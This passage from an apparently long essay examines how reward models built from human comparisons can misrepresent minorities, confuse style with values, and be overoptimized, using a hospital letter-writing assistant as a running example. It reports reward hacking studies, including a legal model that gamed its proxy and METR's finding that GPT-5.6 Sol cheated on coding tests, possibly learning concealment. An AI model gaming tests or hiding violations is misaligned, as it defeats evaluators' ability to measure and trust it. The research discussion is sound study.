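An assistant that maximizes the learned reward would send A, although B has the higher average. The comparisons would have been the same if the minority had preferred B by 1,000 units or by 0.01 units.

However, the average assumes that a unit of utility means the same for every rater. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't supply such a unit, because it leaves the scale of each person's utilities open. If we divide the minority's utilities by 10, B's average falls to 0.4 and A has the higher average. Harsanyi's theorem doesn't help either, because it leaves the weights in the group's sum open. Someone has to judge how strongly people feel compared with one another, but the judgment can be rough. B has the higher average whenever the minority's preference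 is more than 1.5 times as strong as the majority's, and a hospital could reasonably believe that about patients who have to decide on surgery.

Rater errors would help here. If each rater's choices followed the Bradley–Terry formula with her own utilities, the majority would pick A only 73 percent of the time, while the minority would almost always pick B. A would win 44 percent of all comparisons, so B would lead by about 0.25. But this works only if everyone's errors follow the same curve, and it fails for very strong preferences. A rater who prefers B by 10 already picks it almost every time, so a preference of 100 would produce almost the same choices. If the minority were 20 percent instead of 40, A would lead again, even though the average utility would be 0.8 for A and 2 for B.

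### Pooled comparisons work like a vote

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call anything that affects raters' choices but isn't an input to the reward model "hidden context". It can be who the rater is, which criterion she applied, or information she had that the model wasn't given. They prove that with hidden context, a fitted reward model ranks replies by their Borda count, which is each reply's average probability of winning a comparison against the others. The term comes from a voting rule that scores a candidate by how many rivals each voter ranks below it.

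The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, with every pair equally common, and a model flexible enough to give each reply any score. At the best fit, the wins that the model predicts for each reply match the wins it actually had. A higher reward means more predicted wins, so the reply with more actual wins must have the higher reward. (With the small penalty on large rewards that developers sometimes add, the match isn't exact, but the order stays the same.)

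We can add a third reply, C, to the two in the example. The majority ranks all three A, B, C, and the minority ranks them B, C, A.

| Reply | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A majority prefers A to each of the others, but B has the highest average and leads A by about 0.31 in the fitted model. When A and B were the only replies, A led by 0.41. Including C reverses the order of A and B, even though nobody likes C best. A hospital's reward can therefore depend on which drafts its developers happened to include.

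The reversal isn't necessarily a mistake. The minority ranks C between B and A, which suggests that it strongly dislikes A. Siththaranjan and his co-authors show that the Borda count averages each rater's percentile for a reply, whereas expected utility averages the raters' utilities. Pooling therefore builds in a comparison between people, because ranking a reply above one more rival counts equally for every rater, however much she cares.

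Raters can also exploit the rule. If a little more than a third of the majority pretended to prefer C to B, B's average would fall below 60 percent and A would win. The raters would have to know how their answers affect training. Hired reviewers may not know this, but a company that learns from its own users' feedback has more reason to worry.

The learned ranking matches average utility if raters' departures from the average are independent from reply to reply and follow the same distribution for each reply, and if small departures are possible. These conditions could roughly hold for reviewers with slightly different tastes in wording, but they fail when one group cares intensely about one kind of reply. In Siththaranjan and colleagues' example, a company trains a college admissions assistant on feedback from mostly well-off students, who would rather not read about grants for low-income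 students. The assistant learns to mention the grants less, which helps most users slightly and greatly harms the few who need the money.

The paper proves that no algorithm can always rank replies by average utility from comparisons alone. In the two-reply example, the comparisons are the same whether the minority prefers B by 10 units or by 1, but B has the higher average utility in the first case and A in the second. Any algorithm that gives the same ranking for the same data must get one of these cases wrong.

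### When raters apply different criteria

The same problem arises if half of the hospital's reviewers judge candor, the other half judge kindness, and the developers mix their answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this with a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic, in which some comparisons are about which reply is more helpful and others about which is less harmful. They trained one reward model on each kind of comparison and one on both. They then gave each model pairs of replies to prompts that try to trick an assistant into doing something harmful. In each pair, one reply was safe and the other complied with the prompt.

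The model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful reply higher in 52 percent of pairs, compared with 4 percent for the model trained on harmlessness and 25 percent for the combined model. The combined model's scores matched raters' judgments of helpfulness 68 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for the helpfulness model and 50 percent, no better than chance, for the harmlessness model.

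The paper's remedy is to learn a range of possible scores for each reply. A wide range suggests that hidden context affects how raters judge the reply. In one version, ranking replies by a score near the bottom of each one's range reduced the preference for harmful replies to 13 percent, with 66 percent accuracy on helpfulness. A hospital that knows which criterion each reviewer applied can more simply keep the two sets of comparisons separate.

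### What a minority loses

Chakraborty and colleagues prove a related result about groups of raters, which they call an impossibility result. They compare a model trained on the pooled reward with one tailored to a particular group, and measure how much worse the pooled model does by that group's own reward. They show that

gap ≥ k × ε(1 − η) / β²

Here η is the group's share of the raters, and ε measures how much further its preferences are from a comparison group's than any other group's are. β is the strength of the penalty that training usually includes for moving away from the original model. The constant k depends on technical features of the model. The theorem assumes a finite number of groups, unlimited data, an ε above 0, and a reward that is a weighted sum of bounded features of the reply. The guaranteed loss is larger for smaller, more unusual groups.

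"Impossibility" may be too strong a word. If two groups want opposite replies to the same message, and nothing in the message indicates which group sent it, no single model can serve each group as well as a model tailored to that group. Some of the gap in performance therefore comes from sharing one assistant, and would remain even if the developers learned a separate reward for each group.

In experiments that show the effect of pooling on the reward more directly, GPT-4 played raters from two groups with different tastes, and the researchers varied the ratio between the groups. When the groups were the same size, the reward model predicted the second group's choices 70 percent of the time. This fell to 49 percent when the first group was twice as large and to 42 percent when it was ten times as large, while accuracy for the first group stayed a little above 70 percent. At 42 percent, reversing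 the model's predictions would match the minority's choices more often. Real minorities may differ less sharply from the majority than the simulated one did.

As a remedy, the paper sorts raters into groups by their choices, learns a reward for each group, and trains the assistant to raise the lowest of the groups' average rewards. In one test, GPT-4 chose the resulting replies over the original model's 57.5 percent of the time when judging by one group's tastes and 60 percent when judging by the other's. With a single reward trained on equal numbers of both groups, the figures were 56 and 52 percent. The test used only 50 prompts, so the differences could be due to a handful of replies.

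This method requires its own comparison between people. Bradley–Terry rewards have no natural zero, so adding 5 to all of one group's rewards would fit its choices equally well but could change which group counts as worst off. The developers have to choose a zero point for each group, for example by setting the original model's average reward to 0 for both.

### The words that reward models score highest

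These theorems, from 2023 and 2024, assume unlimited comparisons. In practice, a reward model has to score many replies unlike any that raters have compared, and more recent research examines how it handles them.

In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) labeled 6,501 examples from the Anthropic dataset of human comparisons with the value each mainly involved. Information seeking accounted for 37 percent and knowledge or wisdom for 31 percent, but empathy and helpfulness for only 6 percent and justice and rights for 3 percent. The researchers labeled both the replies that raters chose and those they rejected, so the figures are better evidence of what the conversations were about than of what raters rewarded. Still, a model trained on few examples involving justice has little basis for judging replies when justice matters.

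Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, examined ten open reward models, most of them near the top of a public ranking. They asked "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every item in its vocabulary (about 128,000 or 256,000 words, word fragments and symbols) as an answer. One model gave its highest scores to words such as "love", "wonder" and "hope". Another from the same developer ranked "freedom" first, with "opportunity" and "discovery" also near the top. The first model gave its lowest scores mostly to slurs and words for violence, while the second gave them mostly to fragments of computer code. Both also ranked some ordinary terms for minority groups near the bottom.

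The researchers then compared the models with about 1.8 million choices by 12,515 visitors to a website that shows two things, people or ideas and asks which ranks higher. They used Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. It averaged 0.29 between the models and the visitors, and 0.55 between two models. Ignoring ties, a model and the visitors ordered about 65 percent of pairs the same way, and two models about 78 percent. The visitors ranked "Universe" first, while the models ranked it around 320th. The visitors ranked "Black people" around 200th, while the models ranked it around 6,600th. Christian and colleagues suspect that training against harmful replies caused this, because such terms often appear in replies that raters reject.

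The visitors weren't a representative sample, and they saw pictures and answered a different question, so their ranking can't be treated as the correct one. The disagreement among the models is harder to dismiss, because they all answered the same question and developers often treat them as interchangeable. However, one-word answers are an unusual test, and models that disagree about "freedom" might still agree about most letters to patients.

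Some of the differences come from the language model that a reward model is built on. Christian and colleagues found that most models scored common words higher than rare ones. After they adjusted for how positive the words were, the effect remained in eight of the ten models when the question asked for the worst thing ever, but in only two when it asked for the best. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) follows up by comparing reward models built on two families of language models, Llama and Gemma. It traces differences in their scores to the probabilities the original models gave to words before any training on preferences. The biases persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models on different base models, controlling for the source and amount of preference data. Two hospitals that start from different base models could therefore train on the same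 reviews and get different rewards, because part of each score comes from text the network learned from before any reviewer compared two letters.

### The value or the style

Suppose a reviewer always picks the candid letters, which also happen to be the formal ones. Her choices fit a preference for candor and a preference for formality equally well. If people construct their preferences from reasons, such as valuing candor, a system that learns only to favor formality will misjudge letters that have one quality without the other.

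In *Deep Value Benchmark*, Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested which explanation language models follow. Their values include six of Ross's duties, such as fidelity and justice, and five values from a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. They paired these with surface features such as a formal or informal tone. Each model read 5, 20 or 40 examples in which a user always chose one value together with one feature. The model then had to predict the user's choice after the researchers swapped the features. In the hospital's case, the options would then be a candid, informal letter and a kind, formal one.

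Over 104,725 trials with nine models, the prediction followed the value only 30 percent of the time. Every model scored below 50 percent. More examples made almost no difference, and larger models did slightly worse overall than smaller ones. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered the average to 25 percent, and telling them outright to follow the deeper value raised it to only 33 percent.

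People could recognize the values in the options. When the researchers told participants which value a user preferred, the participants predicted her choice correctly in 91 percent of 200 trials. The models also did well when given the relevant values. They seem to have had trouble working out from the examples which value was at stake. The human checks don't measure how often people would have inferred the value from the examples alone, because participants were told what it was.

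A low score isn't always an error, because the examples support both explanations and a user who always chooses formal letters may like formality. Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their perfect overlap between value and feature as a worst case. They tested chat models that read examples in a prompt, so the result is only indirect evidence about reward models trained on comparisons. The models, which include GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are no longer current. Still, the experiment suggests an easy precaution. The hospital can include long candid letters, short evasive ones and informal versions of both in its comparisons, so that style no longer predicts the reviewers' choices.

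### Is a pooled reward good enough?

A developer can defend pooling as a workable compromise, because the assistant has to send some reply and any rule for choosing one will disappoint someone. When reviewers differ only slightly, the pooled ranking is close to the ranking by average utility. When they differ a lot, pooling gives extreme preferences less weight than average utility would. This can be an advantage, and Siththaranjan and colleagues themselves warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Like a weak reductionist, the developer is defending the pooled reward as useful for a purpose, which doesn't imply that the most popular reply is the best one.

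Pluralists answer that developers often don't need to settle on one reply for everybody. Kazeev and Phan (2026) summarize three alternatives from this literature in *Position*. An assistant can present a range of reasonable answers, vary its answers in proportion to how common each view is in a population, or adopt a particular perspective on request. A letter that puts the odds on a separate page would be an example of the first. The table applies the other two to the original example with replies A and B, assuming patients have the same preferences as the raters.

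| Rule | Average for the majority | Average for the minority | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always send A, as the pooled reward recommends | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Always send B | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Send A to a random 60 percent of patients and B to the rest | 0.6 | 4 | 1.96 |
| Let each patient choose | 1 | 10 | 4.6 |

Letting patients choose gives each group its best result, so we can recommend it without comparing one person's utility with another's. The assistant also learns context that was hidden from it. But letting patients choose isn't always possible. Asking a patient whether she wants to see her odds may frighten her, and a hospital can't let every patient choose whose message it answers first.

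For choices people have to make together, *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) shifts attention to who decides. LaCroix argues that a system can have the right objective and be easy to inspect, yet still serve some people to the detriment of others. In practice, institutions have to keep asking whether the system is aligned enough, for whom and with what sacrifices, as conditions change. A hospital would have to ask whether its reviewers resemble its patients, and give patients a way to challenge the reward. This is sensible, but it doesn't provide a rule for combining people's values, so a patients' committee would still have to decide how much the minority's need for the odds should count.

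### Standards that don't depend on raters

Kazeev and Phan agree with pluralists that there is no single set of human values to copy, but argue that some standards shouldn't depend on anyone's preferences. An assistant should aim to be competent, within limits set by factual accuracy, honesty and the law. Developers should check whether it meets these standards using something other than approval. They could test accuracy with forecasting scores, competence with results such as patients' recovery, and honesty by comparing the confidence an assistant expresses with the probabilities it calculates internally. Beyond these standards, tone, conventions and many trade-offs between values can vary with the people the assistant serves.

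Their main reason is that raters reward the wrong things even when they agree with each other. People say they want accurate answers, but they tend to reward answers that match their own views, and non-experts mistake fluency and confidence for quality. If every reviewer prefers a letter that understates a risk, even a method that pools their choices perfectly and counts minority views properly will produce a reward for understating it.

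Measuring results instead of approval creates a different risk. If patients who overestimate a treatment's chances take their medicine more regularly, an assistant trained only on recovery could learn to exaggerate those chances. Kazeev and Phan therefore treat honesty as a requirement that good results can't outweigh.

Other critics of preferences look for standards in agreement between people. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, for example, favors norms negotiated by everyone with a stake. Kazeev and Phan object that the parties might agree on something corrupt or false. But people must also choose the tests and decide which results count. Kazeev and Phan say that the user's goal determines the relevant result, and that people may legitimately disagree when the goal itself is in dispute. They also concede that how strictly an assistant enforces honesty is partly a compromise with what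 users will accept.

Kazeev and Phan's floor would clearly rule out a letter that misstates the odds, however many reviewers liked it. The warm draft about the scan, which leaves the word "cancer" to the doctor, is harder to judge. They count strategic omission for the sake of approval as dishonest, but they let an assistant choose when to give which information, as an honest clinician does. The hospital can't use a calibration test to tell which kind of omission this is, so someone who knows the patient and when she will see her doctor has to decide.

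## Check how the reward behaves when it is optimized hard

A reward model can agree with nearly all of the reviewers' choices and still lead the assistant to write bad letters, because during training the assistant starts to write letters unlike the ones the reviewers compared. The hospital therefore has to check whether the reward model still scores good letters above bad ones once the assistant has been trained to raise those scores.

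### Ten units of drafting effort

Suppose the assistant has 10 units of effort for each letter. It spends x units on candor, such as checking the facts and stating the odds, and y units on kindness. Both have diminishing returns, so the true value of the letter is

V = √x + √y

but the reward counts only x. Before training, the assistant spends 2 units on candor and 8 on kindness. Training then moves effort from kindness to candor.

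| Candor (x) | Kindness (y) | Reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 8 | 4.24 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 3.16 |

At first, the letters improve as the reward increases. The assistant was neglecting candor, so each unit of effort it moves there adds more value than is lost elsewhere, until x reaches 5. After that, moving more effort to candor makes the letters worse. At (8, 2) they are no better than before training, although the reward has quadrupled, and at (10, 0) they are much worse. A hospital that tested the reward only on letters between (2, 8) and (5, 5) would have found that it ranked them perfectly.

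The harm depends on diminishing returns. If the true value were x + y, it would stay at 10 however the assistant divided its effort, and leaving kindness out of the reward would do no harm. The harm also depends on the starting point. An assistant that spent 1 unit on each quality and wasted the rest would start at a value of 2, so even (10, 0) would be an improvement.

### When leaving out a value becomes harmful

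*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) works out when this happens in general. In its model, a person wants more of each of several attributes of the world, but limited resources restrict which combinations are possible. She gives a machine a proxy utility function that rises with some of the attributes and ignores the rest, and the machine raises this proxy as far as possible. If the world settles into a final state, every ignored attribute ends at its lowest possible level, because if one were any higher, the machine could lower it and spend the freed resources on an attribute the proxy includes.

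The lowest level might still be tolerable, so the paper's main theorem gives a condition for real harm. The condition is that, for every level of utility u, the set of possible states that give the person at least u is compact. Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. If the condition holds, then for any incomplete proxy and any u, however low, optimizing the proxy eventually brings her utility down to u or below, provided that an ignored attribute can fall far enough. If the condition fails, a machine could maximize some incomplete proxy while regularly returning her to at least some fixed level of utility.

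Diminishing returns are one way to meet the condition. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the extra utility gained per extra unit of resources devoted to it. In the effort example, the sensitivity of candor is 1/(2√x), which falls from 0.35 at x = 2 to 0.16 at x = 10. The condition holds if each attribute's sensitivity never rises and tends toward 0 as the attribute grows, provided that total utility and total resource use are both sums over the attributes and that no attribute reaches a point where increasing it takes almost no resources.

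Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a website that recommends content. Its designers value the sum of four attributes: ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four amounts can't add up to more than 100, so the best division gives each attribute 5, for a total of 20. If the system maximizes only the sum of revenue and engagement, and the other two attributes can't fall below 0, it ends with about 7.1 each for revenue and engagement, 0 for the other two, and a total of 14.1. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that true utility eventually fell below its starting level whichever two attributes they put in the proxy.

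Real training breaks several of these assumptions. Developers stop long before the reward has reached its maximum. A reward model trained on comparisons of whole letters probably rewards kindness somewhat, even if nobody asked the reviewers about it. And a better assistant may write letters that are both more candid and kinder, so more of one doesn't always mean less of the other. These differences make harm less likely than in the model. But it still seems realistic to assume that people care about more than the reward measures, and that an ignored value can fall a long way, since a letter can be cruel, which is worse than making no effort to be kind.

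### Why almost any proxy could mislead

A more careful designer might look for a proxy that leaves things out but never favors a worse policy over a better one. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, show how rarely such a proxy exists. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

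where J is a policy's expected return. Otherwise the two rewards are unhackable.

In their example, a robot cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. A reward that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot simply chooses which rooms to clean. This reward omits the kitchen but never ranks a worse result above a better one. A reward for the attic alone is hackable, because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning the other two rooms.

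Policies that involve chance are a bigger problem. Suppose an excellent letter has a true value of 10, a decent one 6 and a useless one 0, and the proxy gives them 10, 0 and 0. The proxy never ranks a worse letter above a better one, though it scores decent and useless letters the same. But a policy that picks between an excellent letter and a useless one by coin toss averages 5 on both the proxy and true value. Always sending a decent letter scores 0 on the proxy but has a true value of 6. The proxy therefore ranks the worse policy higher.

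Skalse and colleagues prove that if every policy is available, including those that randomize, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. The result still holds if the designer considers only policies that come close to the maximum reward, or only those that hardly ever randomize. But for any finite list of policies that don't all behave alike, there is always an unhackable proxy that ranks the policies differently from the true reward and doesn't give them all the same return.

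The theorem assumes a finite number of states and actions and a Markov reward. Language models roughly fit the first assumption, since they write texts of limited length from a fixed vocabulary, and they choose their words partly at random. The theorem differs more from practice in counting a proxy as hackable if it has a single reversal, however slight or unlikely. Training starts from an existing model and may never reach the policies that the proxy misranks. Skalse and colleagues point out that some reversals are also harmless, since nobody needs to worry that a robot learning to wash dishes will miss a policy that solves climate change. They acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict and that a hackable proxy won't necessarily lead to hacking.

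*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking in a way that is closer to what developers worry about. The proxy must correlate with the true reward on the behavior of some base policy, such as the assistant before training. Hacking occurs if a policy optimized for the proxy has a lower true reward than the base policy. In the effort example, hacking would begin only beyond (8, 2), although the letters start getting worse at (5, 5). A hospital that relied on this definition to detect problems could lose everything it had gained from training before it detected one.

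### A rare letter with the highest score

A high correlation doesn't prevent hacking. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example with three possible outputs, which could be three kinds of letter:

| Letter | How often the assistant writes it | True quality | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Vague | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Odd | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

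The reward is 60 percent true quality and 40 percent an irrelevant feature that the odd letter has a lot of. Across the letters the assistant normally writes, reward and quality are highly correlated, at about 0.88, because the odd letter is rare.

Now suppose the assistant writes several drafts and sends the one with the highest reward, a method called best-of-n sampling. With one draft, the average quality is 0.74. With four, it rises to 0.84, because the assistant usually has a clear letter to choose. But more drafts also make it more likely that one of them is odd, and an odd letter always gets the highest reward. With 19 drafts the average quality is back to 0.74, and with 100 it is 0.47, even though the reward model is the same throughout.

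### The overoptimization curves of 2022

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this rise and fall in language models. Paying people to judge enough answers would have cost too much, so they replaced human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model. They had it label 100,000 comparisons and trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized GPT-3 models against the proxies and recorded how the gold model's score changed.

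They measured how far each model had moved from its starting point by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to the same answers. For best-of-n sampling it is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 0.6 for four drafts and 5.9 for a thousand. If d is the square root of this divergence, the gain R in gold score closely followed

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling

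R = d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning

Here α reflects how much the gold score rises at first, and β how quickly that gain shrinks. In the formula for best-of-n sampling, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the gain peaks at 1 when d is 2 and disappears when d is 4. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data for up to 1,000 drafts and later confirmed it with 60,000.

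Larger proxies and proxies trained on more comparisons gave better gold scores, but those trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. Larger language models gained less from optimization but didn't overoptimize more. Adding a penalty for divergence had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on the training settings.

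They also explain why random error in the proxy isn't enough to produce the fall. If the proxy's score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with equal variance, a letter that scores 10 points above average is, on average, 5 points better than average. The hospital gets half the improvement it expected, but letters with higher scores are still better on average. Quality falls as the score rises only if there is another kind of error, such as one that grows in the unusual letters that optimization finds.

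The main limitation of these experiments is that the gold model may share mistakes with the proxies. If both score confident language too highly, for example, answers that become more confident will be recorded as better. Overoptimization also occurs in training methods that learn directly from comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found similar curves for these methods by fitting the reinforcement learning formula to how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers.

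### Measurements from 2026

How far it is safe to optimize depends partly on how many comparisons the reward model has learned from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the achievable gain is roughly proportional to

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the largest divergence that the developers allow. If K is smaller than log M, the hospital could gain by optimizing further. If K is larger, the data can't support any more improvement, and further optimization risks making things worse. Because of the logarithm, data helps slowly. To double log M, a hospital with 1,000 comparisons would need 1,000,000.

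Aouad and colleagues derive the formula for a simple model in which the qualities of possible answers are independent and normally distributed. They tested how the gain depends on M using a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they looked for the number of drafts, up to 8,192, that gave the highest gold score. When the labels contained no errors, the formula explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation in that highest score. A formula with log M in place of its square root fit the smallest proxies about equally well, so it is less certain that the gain follows this exact formula than that it grows slowly with M. They haven't yet tested the formula with human judges, or with models that learn from the reward instead of choosing among finished drafts.

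*Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a model and checked it against correct answers to legal questions instead of a gold model. On 320 questions that the model hadn't seen in training, its accuracy fell by 43 percentage points. It got 141 questions wrong that it had answered correctly before training, and corrected only 4 that it had gotten wrong. Meanwhile, its answers came to look more like good legal answers, with more citations and legal jargon, and grew by 86 words on average.

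The decline began early in training. Between steps 15 and 45 of 476, the proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09, while accuracy on a separate set of 84 questions fell from 50 to 33 percent. The measured divergence was still below 0.01. Gao and colleagues had warned that a very small but well-aimed change can alter a model's behavior substantially, so a hospital shouldn't assume that its assistant is safe just because its measured divergence is small.

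The legal model's accuracy was already falling at the first checkpoints, whereas Gao and colleagues' gold scores rose before they fell. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) explains that optimizing an imperfect proxy can also improve quality throughout, or reduce it before improving it. Scoring every letter exactly 3 points too high, for instance, does no harm, because the ranking stays the same. The effect depends on whether the errors favor the letters that optimization makes more common.

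A reward model may also be more robust to optimization if it learns from more than scores. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) compares proxies trained on an expert model's written feedback with proxies trained only on its scores. The score-only proxies were much less robust. In every round of training, the model began to overoptimize against them within 200 steps.

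### One model, three time horizons

A single figure can mislead even when nobody trains on it, because someone has to decide what counts as success. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had this problem in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's 50 percent time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test included more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

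METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup. It defines cheating as raising the result by exploiting a bug in the test or using a forbidden strategy, instead of solving the task as intended. The estimate depended heavily on how METR scored those attempts:

| Cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
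| Count as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. More tasks might narrow the confidence intervals, but they wouldn't settle which row to report, because the rows measure different things. Counting cheating as failure measures what the model achieves within the rules, while counting it as success measures what the model achieves by any means. Excluding the cheating attempts isn't neutral, because it left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

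The hospital's average score for candor has the same problem. Suppose six of ten letters earn an 8 honestly, and the other four get a 10 by a method the hospital has forbidden. The average is 4.8 if those four letters count as 0, 8 if the hospital leaves them out, and 8.8 if it keeps their scores. Someone who sees only the average can't tell which rule the hospital used, or whether it noticed the forbidden method.

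METR adds that it could become more worried if future models showed much less bad behavior, because they may have learned to avoid detection. The number of detected violations is itself a proxy, so training a model to reduce it could produce either better behavior or better concealment.

### When people adopt the score

People can also start to treat a number they introduced for convenience as the goal itself. In *Value Capture* (2024), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes how this happens. Someone has values that are rich, subtle or still forming, and an institution or device offers a simplified version of them, often as a number. The simplified version then comes to dominate her reasoning, even though she hasn't adapted it to her own situation.

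Nguyen tells of a couple who wore step counters on a holiday with friends and refused to go to the opera because it wouldn't give them enough steps. He doubts they ever decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship. The count was clearer than anything else they cared about. His main evidence comes from a study of American law schools by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder. Before a magazine began ranking the schools, applicants often thought about what kind of lawyer they wanted to be and looked for a school with a matching mission. Afterward, most seemed to want the highest-ranked school that would take them. The applicants seem to have changed what they wanted, whereas Nguyen points out that the schools may only have changed in response to incentives, since a lower rank meant fewer donations and applicants.

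In a subtler form, which Nguyen calls application capture, people still describe their values as before but use the metric to decide whether they have lived up to them. An academic still says she cares about understanding but judges her articles by how often others cite them. A doctor might sincerely say she values honesty while approving any letter with a candor score above 8.

Nguyen thinks value capture is sometimes acceptable. People often choose it, because a clear target helps them exercise or learn a language. He objects that institutions design their metrics to be easy to count and compare, so the metrics can't reflect how a particular person's life goes when she follows them. He used to measure his rock climbing by the standard difficulty scale, and was miserable. He began to enjoy it once he looked for elegant climbs instead.

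Nguyen distinguishes value capture from the controlled use of a proxy. A person can aim for a number of steps each day and ask after a few months whether she feels healthier. If not, she changes the target or drops it. The number guides her daily choices, but she uses her fuller idea of health to decide whether to keep it. This is close to weak reductionism. In value capture, as Nguyen put it in an interview quoted in Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026), "the simplified version takes over". A weak reductionist can in this way come to act like a strong one without accepting any argument for strong reductionism.

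### Stopping early and correcting often

A developer can reply that nobody has to optimize a reward without limit or keep it forever. The effort example supports this. The hospital can reward candor to move the assistant from (2, 8) to (5, 5) and then stop. If the assistant overshoots to (7, 3), the hospital can reward kindness for a while.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a general version. At each review, the person builds the proxy from the attributes that would currently benefit her most per unit of resources. Near the current state, raising this proxy also raises her true utility. She can keep improving this way until too many attributes are equally beneficial per unit of resources for her to single out the best ones. The guarantee holds only if the machine changes the world slowly compared with the time between reviews, and if it puts all the resources it frees by sacrificing an ignored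 attribute into the proxy. Without the second condition, the machine might destroy a great deal of kindness for a tiny gain in candor, and the only safe choice in the worst case is to switch it off immediately.

There is some evidence that correcting the reward works in practice, but only for a short time. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, new feedback made the score-only proxy agree with the expert again, but the model soon overoptimized against the updated proxy. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that retraining reward models on new human feedback slows overoptimization, but that each round helps less than the last. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, the best policy for a repaired reward is at least as good as a chosen reference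 policy. The hospital would then be no worse off than with the reference policy, but its letters still might not be good.

Correction may matter more as systems become more capable. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) accept that most known reward hacking is benign and that developers can typically fix it by changing the objective. But they give conditions under which a sufficiently capable system with a fixed objective about outcomes tends to cause a catastrophe, even though simple or random behavior would be safe. Under these conditions, limiting the system's capabilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and produces valuable results.

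In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) also locates the danger in fixed objectives, arguing that a specification of values becomes a trap once people stop revising it in response to what it governs. He thinks a fixed specification is often adequate for a tool with a limited task and outside monitoring, and the hospital's assistant could be such a tool. His argument relies partly on Berlin's claim that some values have no common measure, which he treats as more firmly established than it is. But the case for revision doesn't depend on that claim. In the effort example, the true value √x + √y is a single number, and the fixed reward for candor still fails.

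A strong reductionist can therefore say that the hospital optimized the wrong number. The failure matters more to a weak reductionist, because whether a number is good enough for a purpose depends on how hard the hospital optimizes it. In the example with the odd letter, the reward is useful for choosing among four drafts but harmful for choosing among 100. Nobody can check a hospital's claim that its reward is suitable for "improving letters" unless the hospital also says how hard it will optimize that reward.

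Skalse and colleagues raise a more basic problem for weak reductionism. If we treat the reward for a narrow task as a proxy for everything people value, the pair is always hackable. They write that this suggests a reward has to encode people's broad values or risk being hacked. If every usable reward had to meet that standard, a weak reductionist would also need a number that stood for everything people value. But the theorem only rules out a guarantee over all policies, so a narrow reward may still give useful results over a few. They warn against drawing strong conclusions from the theorem, and suggest limiting the available policies or the amount of optimization. They also recommend using a learned reward to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validating the policy before deploying it.

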